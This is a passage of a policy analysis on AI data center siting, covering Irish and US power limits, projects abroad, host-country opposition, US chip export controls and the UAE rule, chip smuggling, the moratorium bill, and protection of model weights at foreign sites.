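Data centers use around 22 percent of Ireland's electricity and roughly half of metered electricity in and around Dublin, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*. In November 2021 the country's energy regulator told grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if that was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but the law firm William Fry argues in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria were strict enough to amount to one.

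The regulator replaced this rule in December 2025, after four years. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the terms for data centers above roughly 10 MW. They must be able to provide on-demand power plants on site or nearby, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of their annual electricity use. Grid operators must also consider whether the area is short of power. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) stresses that the data centers' generators must also supply homes and businesses.

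It is unclear how much of the blocked capacity went to other countries. Growth in other European cities after 2021 would not show how much moved there, because demand for AI was rising everywhere. The Irish terms show one way a long restriction can end. A company that can pay for its own power plants can build again, but smaller developers may find the terms hard to meet.

### The 2024 warning about American power

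In 2024 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the United States might not have enough electricity to keep AI training in the country. It said AI data centers worldwide could need over 130 GW more power by 2030, while American generating capacity was forecast to grow by only 30 GW, much of it solar and wind, which do not run around the clock. If nothing changed, most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad. Most training might have to happen abroad too, even if the United States gave it priority over inference.

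The United States has probably not lost most AI training to other countries so far. Epoch AI estimates that the country received 78 percent of the AI compute added worldwide in the first half of 2026, though companies rarely disclose where they train a particular model. SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2027 also put most of the world's new capacity in the United States.

The Institute's forecast of demand has held up better than its concern about where data centers would be built. If the world adds over 50 GW in 2027 alone, it could easily need 130 GW more by 2030. But the Institute was warning about what would happen if power supply did not grow faster, and it recommended generating electricity on site, particularly with gas turbines, as many developers have since done.

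Bitcoin mines provided another domestic option. Philpot reports that publicly traded miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. American hashrate fell by about 8 percent in one quarter of 2026, partly because some sites were switching to this work. A mine already has land and a large power supply, so converting one can save an AI developer years of waiting for a grid connection.

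The warning could still come true. The Institute expected the largest training clusters to need about 5 GW by 2030, around five times as much as the largest in early 2026, and local opposition is much stronger than it was in 2024.

### What American companies have built abroad, and why

American companies were building data centers abroad long before the backlash. Google opened one in Hamina, Finland, in 2011, and Facebook opened one in Luleå, Sweden, in 2013. The table lists some more recent projects with American owners, tenants or partners. It draws on the Institute for Progress, the New Republic article by Barnes, reports on Stargate UAE and Johor, and a 2024 survey of the Gulf deals by Transformer, an AI policy publication. Some of the projects announced earlier may have since progressed or stalled.

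| Project | Last reported status | Reasons given by companies or analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE, for OpenAI | 200 MW of buildings complete in December 2026; 5 GW planned for the whole campus | Users in the region |
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Under construction in 2024 | Power, lighter permitting, Gulf capital |
| Amazon, Saudi Arabia | $5.3 billion for at least three data centers, committed by 2024 | Power, lighter permitting, Gulf capital |
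| Equinix, UAE | Fourth data center opened in September 2024 | Power, lighter permitting, Gulf capital |
| Amazon and Microsoft, Johor | Investment during the boom | Limits in Singapore, growth of AI |
| Google, Uruguay | $850 million project announced in 2024 | Land, renewable power |
| CloudHQ, Querétaro, Mexico | $4.8 billion campus announced in September 2025 | Land, renewable power, closeness to the United States |
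| Scala, Brazil | 5 GW campus proposed in 2024 | Demand for power that the United States could not meet |

Dollar commitments and planned gigawatts make the foreign buildout look larger than it is. The 200 MW at Stargate UAE is less than 1 percent of what SemiAnalysis expects the top 20 American states to add in 2027.

Companies seldom say whether a foreign site will train models or run them. OpenAI has emphasized the number of users within reach of Stargate UAE, which suggests the site will run models. Equinix mostly rents space to other companies, so its tenants decide how the computing is used. Only the campuses in Abu Dhabi and Brazil, if fully built, would reach the 5 GW that the Institute for Progress expects the largest training clusters to need, and the Brazilian campus was a proposal.

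Companies cited a shortage of electricity in the United States as a reason to build abroad well before the 2026 moratoriums. American-owned Scala pitched its Brazilian campus on that basis. A $30 billion fund set up by the investment company BlackRock and an Emirati partner also cited "severe capacity bottlenecks", although it planned facilities in the United States as well as abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher quoted by Transformer, attributed the interest in foreign sites to a "power crunch". Transformer also blamed American regulation. Federal regulators had blocked an Amazon plan to draw more power from a nuclear plant, and Meta had reportedly dropped a site because a rare bee lived nearby. But Transformer did not report that either company moved its project abroad.

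Politics in Washington has also influenced where data centers are built. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly discussed building in the UAE and turned to American sites after U.S. officials objected. OpenAI later announced Stargate UAE with the Trump administration's support.

**No developer has been documented losing an American site to local opposition and then building the same project abroad.** The New Republic presents Latin America as an escape from American anger over data centers, but it names no blocked American project that moved there, and several of its examples predate the 2026 backlash.

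The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that opposition has no effect. A company that moves its next project abroad may never mention the county that refused its last one. A developer refused in June 2026 would also barely have had time to choose a foreign site by December.

### Resistance in the host countries

Kump (2026) argues in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* that data centers go "wherever saying no isn't an option". In Johor, however, residents and officials soon began to object to them.

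AMRO reports that in the second half of 2024 Johor rejected about 30 percent of the data center applications it had received over five months, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. In late 2025, Johor banned two categories of data center that can use up to 50 million liters of water a day. In February 2026, residents of southern Johor held Malaysia's first protests against a data center complex.

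The main concern is future demand for water, since data centers do not yet use much of it. A state official told Johor's assembly that the state's 19 data centers took 1.05 percent of its treated water supply, according to The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026). Alhadjri's *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (2026) reports that in October a federal minister complained that states sometimes approved projects without checking whether they had enough water.

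By late November, Johor had approved 21 million liters of treated water a day for data centers that had asked for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). AMRO estimates that conventional cooling takes 4.2 million liters a day for every 100 MW. At that rate, the approved water would cool 500 MW, about 7% of the 7,000 MW planned. The rest would need alternatives such as treated wastewater, which the Chinese operator ZDATA says it uses in Johor, or closed-loop cooling, which Japan's NTT plans to use there.

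Some of Malaysia's limits favor AI. In February 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that the government was restricting new data centers unrelated to AI (Kamel, 2026, *PM*). An American AI company might therefore get approval more easily than an ordinary cloud provider.

In Querétaro, the center of Mexico's data center industry, residents and local journalists link the growth of data centers to blackouts and water restrictions. The New Republic notes that the cause is disputed, since aging infrastructure may be partly to blame. Mexico does not require data centers to report their water or electricity use. This weakens oversight, because outsiders cannot easily check either side's claims, and makes it harder for opponents to build a case.

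In 2024, Indigenous leaders in Chile opposed a planned Google data center, calling it a "saqueo", or plunder. Indigenous leaders in the Brazilian state of Ceará say nobody consulted them before construction of a data center began on their land. Brazil's government has proposed tax breaks for data centers that commit to clean energy and reserve 10 percent of their processing capacity for the domestic market, but the plan was still under debate in August 2026.

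Northern Europe is not immune either. Norway turned against new Bitcoin mines in 2025, according to Philpot, though that policy did not cover AI.

JLL estimates that 57 percent of data center projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025. The causes included residents' objections and problems with grid connections and equipment. A developer that moves abroad to escape opposition at home may therefore face it again a few years later, especially if other companies have moved to the same place.

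Tighter rules in one country can also push projects to another. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that Thailand was already receiving more inquiries as Malaysia increased its scrutiny. AMRO considers Malaysia's data center rules more systematic than those in Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam, and says investors have more confidence in Malaysia's legal enforcement, especially on data privacy. Companies that left Singapore for Johor moved to one of the region's better-regulated countries, but companies that Johor now turns away may go somewhere with weaker rules.

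## Export controls on chips in data centers abroad

A developer that leaves Texas for Finland, Malaysia or the Gulf still needs advanced AI chips, and nearly all of the best ones are American designs. The U.S. government can therefore stop a foreign data center from opening even after the host country has approved it, or make the owner accept conditions on who may use the chips. The extent of this power depends on the host country, the buyer and the export rules, which the government has changed repeatedly since January 2025.

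### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. They apply to goods shipped from the United States and to many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because products that its German subsidiaries had made with American technology went to Huawei. The controls cover Nvidia's chips for the same reason, although a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them.

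Whether a chip needs a license depends first on its performance. The regulations use a score called total processing performance:

**total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number**

Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Chips that score 4,800 or more fall in the most tightly controlled category.

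Export controls also depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, including A:5 for close allies and D:1, D:4 and D:5 for countries that raise concerns about national security, missiles or arms embargoes. The rules require a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS enforces this only for the three D groups, with some exceptions, and for companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Saudi Arabia is in one of the D groups, but Finland, Canada and Malaysia are not.

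BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever outside the United States it operates. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by building a data center in Malaysia. But the guidance does not require data centers to switch off chips they already have.

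BIS can refuse a license, grant it, or grant it with conditions. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which in January opened the way for sales of H200-class chips to China, sets detailed conditions. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the number of the same chips sold to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

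After delivery, officials can visit a site to check that the chips are there and that the owner is using them as promised. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE for these checks. Its chief said in July 2026 that enforcement was understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work in fiscal 2026 and has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

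### Why a foreign site can give Washington more leverage

A foreign data center can give Washington more leverage than a domestic one because BIS can attach conditions to export licenses. A buyer in Saudi Arabia has to accept those conditions to get the chips, while a company buying chips for a data center in Texas needs no export license. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that early Gulf licenses carried "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and limited China's remote access to the chips.

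This leverage can last beyond the first shipment. In the Carnegie model, the owner replaces its chips after four years and might not get a license for the new ones if it has broken its promises.

Washington gains no such leverage, however, when a data center moves from Texas to Finland or Malaysia, because BIS doesn't enforce a license requirement for most buyers there. At a site in Texas, the government can send inspectors, get a court order or pass a new law, but BIS cannot easily recover chips after they are exported. The threat to refuse a license is also weak if the government badly wants the sale.

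Licensing also affects whether moving abroad is worthwhile. In the Carnegie model, a six-month delay costs an American site about as much as the UAE's entire peacetime advantage. If a delay costs a UAE site a similar sum, a finished site that waited six months for its chip license would lose that advantage. The wait would cost much less if the license arrived during the 22 months of preparation and construction. Until July 2026, the wait for chips was a serious argument against building in the Gulf.

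### From the Diffusion Rule to the Gulf licenses

The Biden administration tried to set worldwide limits on chip exports in its last week. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on January 15, 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that 18 allies in Tier 1 faced virtually no restrictions, while most other countries, in Tier 2, faced caps on the number of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse a license for exports to Tier 3 countries, such as China.

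American cloud companies could apply for a general authorization to build in Tier 2 countries without a license for each shipment. In return, the rule limited where they could put their AI compute:

| Location | Limit on a company's total AI compute |
| --- | --- |
| Outside the United States | 50 percent |
| Outside the United States and Tier 1 countries | 25 percent |
| In any single Tier 2 country | 7 percent |

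A company with 10 GW of AI compute could therefore have put up to 5 GW abroad, including up to 2.5 GW in Tier 2 countries and up to 0.7 GW in the UAE. It would have needed over 71 GW worldwide to fill the 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi on its own.

These caps addressed, more directly than any rule since, the fear that opposition at home would push compute into countries with weaker oversight. They left American companies ample room to move projects to Canada or Finland, both in Tier 1, but limited how much compute could go to the Gulf. They would not have stopped a company still below the limits from moving a blocked project to the UAE.

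The caps never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It did so in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation. A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

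Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026, then withdrew it on March 13. In July the head of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the old rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Until the old rule is rescinded, a later administration could try to enforce its caps, possibly after companies have spent billions on data centers that exceed them.

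Even after the Diffusion Rule was dropped, older rules still required a license for each chip sale to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so chips did not immediately go to the Gulf. In November 2025, Commerce authorized the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each allotment was enough for a 100-megawatt data center. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. By July 2026, only a first batch of unknown size had reached G42.

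Concern within the US government about the UAE's ties to China contributed to the delay, as did a dispute over whether the UAE had kept its promises to invest in America. Just Security also notes that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser invested half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy. The timing makes Washington's conditions look more negotiable, though it does not prove that the investment influenced the licenses.

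### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE from its less favored country groups into A:5, alongside America's close allies. Just Security wrote that the change gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology, but the law firm Morgan Lewis stressed that the rule did not generally make it easier to export advanced chips to the UAE.

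The text of the rule supports parts of both accounts. In most A:5 countries, BIS doesn't enforce a license requirement for advanced chips unless the buyer has a parent company in China or another embargoed country. For the UAE alone, it kept the requirement but exempted buyers on a published list. Both the company receiving the chips and every end user must be on it:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
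- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries, with no end date.

Everyone else still needs a license or a place on the list. BIS says it will look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company, but MGX has no exemption. Companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

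The list is short, but it includes most of the companies likely to build very large AI data centers in the UAE. OpenAI, Oracle and G42 are the main partners in Stargate UAE. The exemptions don't cap quantity or impose security conditions like those BIS attached to earlier licenses. "Near-unfettered" is therefore a fair description of how many chips G42 can buy until April 2027, but not of the position of an unlisted Emirati company.

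The rule explicitly requires even listed companies to get a license for certain prohibited uses and users. G42 and Core42 must also "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

The deadline gives G42 a reason to behave well until then, and security measures it adopted under earlier licenses may stay in place. But the rule does not require G42 to return chips bought before the deadline, so it could stockpile them before then. It is also unclear whether someone who rents G42's chips over a network counts as an end user. If not, a listed company could rent them to an unlisted one. Just Security concludes that the change removed the limits on Chinese remote access because those limits were conditions of licenses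 that G42 no longer needs.

The table shows who needed a license for the most advanced chips after the July rule.

| Buyer | License needed? |
| --- | --- |
| Company building in the United States | No |
| American company in Finland, Canada or Malaysia | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No |
| Microsoft or OpenAI in the UAE | No |
| G42 in the UAE | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Unlisted company in the UAE | Yes |
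| Any company in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Yes, and BIS will normally refuse |

The rule made it easier for an American company with a blocked project to move to the UAE, because a listed company no longer has to wait for a license or risk a refusal. It also removed much of the leverage that might have let Washington control a Gulf site more easily than a domestic one. Washington now has more of that leverage over Saudi Arabia, but Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar treatment.

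### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese companies can get around the controls by having chips smuggled to them or by using chips that stay in another country.

Smugglers typically use front companies and lie about who will use the chips. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million worth of servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

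Court cases cover only the smugglers who get caught. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, a wide range that reflects how little outsiders know about the trade. Its median estimate was 140,000, which would be more chips than OpenAI's site in Abilene had in December 2025, although most of the smuggled chips were probably less powerful. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

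Chinese companies can often rent chips abroad legally. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, and they used the data on the drives to train an AI model. If each server held the usual eight chips, they had about 2,400 chips. The company could bring the resulting model into China even though the chips never entered the country.

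The law that authorizes export controls does not explicitly cover remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). BIS can restrict remote access through license conditions, but these don't apply to a Malaysian company that needs no license. As a result, an exporter sending H200 chips to China has to list certain remote users, while one sending better chips to a Malaysian cloud company generally does not.

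The same remote-access gap exists inside the United States. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a House bill prompted by concern that Chinese users can rent chips from American cloud providers. Moving a data center from Virginia to Johor therefore does not create the problem, though it may make remote access harder to investigate.

Leakage of chips or computing power to China probably depends more on who operates a data center than on which country it is in. If Microsoft builds in Malaysia because it could not build in Virginia, it will presumably screen customers in much the same way, and helping smugglers would endanger its whole business. A small local company that buys chips to rent them out has less to lose. Opposition to data centers in the United States would increase leakage mainly if chips meant for American companies went to such operators instead.

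Congress was moving to tighten both kinds of control in December 2026:

| Measure | What it would do | Status on December 4, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to remote use of controlled chips | In the Senate since January 2026; not law |
| Remote-access language in the defense bill | Restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers | Congressional leaders had agreed to include it |
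| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defense bill |

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the chip measures to the annual defense bill. The measures had a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but the final text was not yet public.

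If the Chip Security Act passes, it would not take full effect immediately. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the bill's requirements. That version would let the department choose periodic audits, and Rehman objects that operators who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. A final law could differ from this version.

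On November 30, without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track its chips for US government audits. The tracking may help in countries where BIS doesn't require a license.

Any remote-access law would let the US government restrict a Chinese customer's use of American chips wherever the chips are, in Malaysia as well as Virginia. But the data center operator would still have to find out who its customers were, and some customers would use front companies, as smugglers do.

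### How far American law reaches through American operators

The US government can also exert control through the American companies that run data centers abroad. International law lets countries regulate their own companies' conduct in other countries, as well as what happens on their own territory. American law, for example, can compel an American cloud company to hand over data stored in another country.

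*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much foreign compute the US government might reach in this way. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries. The projects included existing and planned data centers, supercomputers and computing clouds, together worth $360 billion. The researchers then recorded the nationality of each project's operator, the company that ran the facility or provided cloud services from it.

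| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects' value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half of their value, because they ran the biggest ones. To estimate total American reach, Richardson and colleagues took another firm's figure that 54 percent of the world's large-scale data center capacity was in the United States. They then added the American-operated share of the rest:

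**0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76**

Using the share for AI projects gives 80 percent. This method assumes that American companies operate as large a share of capacity in China as elsewhere, which they do not. Epoch AI's cluster shares for May 2025, 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, allow a rough correction. If American companies operate 56 percent of the remaining 10 percent and none of China's share, about 81 percent of compute is within American legal reach. The two estimates are close partly by luck, since they start from different measures of where compute is.

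The estimate is also uncertain because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment value. Without those projects, the American share rises to about 75 percent, but the unidentified operators may differ from the known ones. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE. Investment is only a rough proxy for computing power, and some planned projects may never open.

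Washington can control chips that are already abroad by regulating the American companies that operate them. Export licenses do this poorly. A new American law could, for instance, require a US company to keep records of who uses its chips in Norway, or to stop serving a particular customer. Richardson and colleagues expect such measures to become more important if foreign companies find substitutes for American chips.

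Legal authority over chips abroad does not guarantee control of them. The host state may forbid what American law requires, and its police can enter the data center, while American officials usually need its permission. Richardson and colleagues think Washington would probably have to negotiate with host countries. American leverage may be weak in India, for example, which ranks among the best alternatives to the United States in the Carnegie model but has over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

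The US government therefore keeps more authority over an American hyperscaler that moves its own project abroad than over a Gulf company that buys the same chips. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, which gives the government authority over their conduct there. It would have no such authority over a campus operated by G42 unless G42 really became an American company.

The government can also restrict exports of the models themselves. In 2026 it temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Such controls could in principle stop an American developer from sending a model's weights to a foreign data center, even if the chips there needed no license.

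### Whether the moratorium bill would stop relocation

The nationwide moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also addresses relocation abroad. Section 4 of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require in the United States. The ban would take effect the day the bill became law.

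In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Sanders, the sponsors present the export ban as a way to stop a global race. The ban would also block the most obvious way around a moratorium, building data centers abroad, so The Washington Times's warning that a federal moratorium would send investment overseas does not apply to this bill.

Few countries, if any, would pass the test. A country would need laws that make companies get government approval before releasing AI products, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. Its laws would also have to ban subsidies for data centers, let affected communities reject them, and protect the climate, electricity bills and union jobs. The European Union regulates advanced AI models but does not require government approval before every release. If read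 strictly, the clause would cut off Finland and Canada as well as the UAE.

The bill does not define "comparable," and the Commerce Secretary would have to apply the test. An administration that wanted to help American companies build abroad could interpret the term broadly and approve many countries. Critics would object that few of those countries had laws close to the ones required, and a court might have to decide.

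The clause covers chips, computers, networking equipment and storage if the buyer will use them in an AI data center or otherwise to train or run AI at scale. The ban also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them. How far it applies to chips made in Taiwan would depend on the existing principle that American rules can cover foreign goods made with American technology. The bill defines "artificial intelligence data center" only for the section on construction, which leaves the term undefined in the section on exports.

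China's ban on Bitcoin mining suggests how much the export clause could matter. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW of data center capacity in 2028. If a moratorium without the clause blocked all of it, and 31 percent moved abroad, the lower estimate of leakage from China's ban, companies would build about 19 GW in other countries. Foreign grids could hardly absorb that much in one year, but the pressure to move would be enormous. With a strictly enforced export ban, almost none of those data centers could get American chips.

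Some AI development would still move abroad despite the bill. The bill covers hardware but not the rental of computing, so an American company could rent chips already in foreign data centers. It could outbid existing customers for the computing it needs for training, leaving those customers with less. This would require no new buildings, but existing capacity abroad would limit how much work could move.

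Smuggling would also become more profitable. BIS mainly tries to keep advanced chips from China and a limited group of other countries. Under a strict reading of the bill, the agency would have to keep ordinary servers and networking equipment out of AI data centers almost everywhere, including in allied countries whose governments might not help. BIS is short of staff and would struggle to do this.

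In the longer run, the ban would give every country a reason to buy chips that are not subject to American law. China already makes some of its own chips and could keep building data centers with them while construction stopped in the United States. America's share of the world's compute could then fall even if no American project moved abroad.

The bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, which reports nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House. The Democratic majorities that take control of both chambers in January may be more receptive, but Trump could veto the bill. A compromise that kept the halt on construction but dropped the export ban would do the most to push data centers abroad.

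## Protecting model weights and data centers abroad

Export controls govern who gets the chips, but a running data center also holds model weights, which are much easier to carry away. The research organization RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of the largest models at the time took up terabytes, which fit on a few hard drives. Many of a model's safeguards are in its weights, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so a thief could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

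### Which threats depend on location

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to the weights. Most of these methods work about equally well in any country. Hackers can break in over a network, use stolen passwords or exploit flaws in software the developer bought. An employee in San Francisco with access to the weights can steal or leak them wherever the chips are.

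Seven of the 38 are forms of physical access, ranging from trespassing to military takeover, and these do depend on the site. The site also affects which technicians, guards and contractors the company can choose and how well it can check their backgrounds. If the site is abroad, a second government can order the company to disclose data or let officials in. The location also determines which countries could attack the building in a war.

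RAND mostly considered foreign spies working in secret. It warned that protecting weights would be much harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations within their own borders, but did not name those countries.

American data centers are not automatically secure. RAND cites breaches at US intelligence agencies, nuclear plants, Google and Microsoft, and a government assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate American critical infrastructure. Moving compute abroad therefore weakens security only to the extent that the foreign site is riskier than an American one.

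The choice of data center site is becoming more important as companies improve security in their own offices. Developers have sometimes kept model weights on researchers' laptops but increasingly hold them only in data centers, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

### RAND's five security levels, and how far companies have come

RAND defined each level by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

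| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

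In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker needs only one way in. Since guards, buildings and hardware suppliers all count toward a security level, a company that reaches SL4 in Texas does not automatically have it in Abu Dhabi.

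A year later, no company had reached even SL3, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one leak of a leading model by 2024, but the two findings are consistent if the person who leaked it had authorized access. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because most intrusions by states go undiscovered for years.

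Some security commitments depend on what the models can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company as saying it will adopt protections based on RAND's report "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. By then it may be too late for a data center, because its walls and wiring are hard to change once it is running.

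For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the measures that take years to prepare. The March draft comes from a task force that includes security staff from frontier developers. It aims to make Security Level 5 (SL5), which is security against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion to spend, possible by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a RAND author, also calls for a national effort to reach that level.

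The draft would keep weights on a network with no outside connection. Within it, each group of machines that handles weights would sit in a single building, and hardware would cap how fast data could leave. The cap works by making theft slow:

**time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ maximum rate of outflow**

Capping how fast data can leave a data center gives the company time to notice if someone is copying the weights. For example, if the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 megabyte per second (both invented numbers), copying them takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such caps work without crippling legitimate use. Caps should suit a training site better than one that serves millions of users. They don't stop someone from carrying out the drives, so locks and staff matter more as caps become more effective.

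### The four risks in the Brookings paper

In August 2026, Brookings set out four risks of foreign data centers. It did not estimate their likelihood, leaving that to later papers in the series.

Spies, criminals or insiders could steal weights and research, damage equipment, or gain hidden access that lets them manipulate the models. This can happen at domestic sites too, but Brookings is concerned about how much value a frontier site concentrates in one place.

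A host government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Even close allies have their own laws and intelligence agencies, and their interests do not always match America's.

If much of America's AI capacity were in one foreign country, that country could use it as leverage in a dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive. Brookings cautiously compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. The United States might also end up promising to defend the host country.

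Data centers are hard to hide, and an attacker can shut one down without destroying the chips by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling. A treaty with the host country cannot rule out a physical attack by a third party.

Weights can also be stolen from sites that only run models, which qualifies Brookings' view that these risks are greatest at sites that develop frontier models. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, notes that training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, whereas inference often runs on rented chips in shared data centers in many places, with the same weights in use for a long time. A company that trains in Texas but serves its newest model from ten other countries exposes the weights to theft in each of them.

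A development site also holds unreleased models and research methods. The methods are hard to protect anywhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. Methods spread through researchers more than through chips, so a training site abroad exposes fewer of them if the researchers stay home.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

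Physical attack was the most hypothetical of these risks until 2026. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces.

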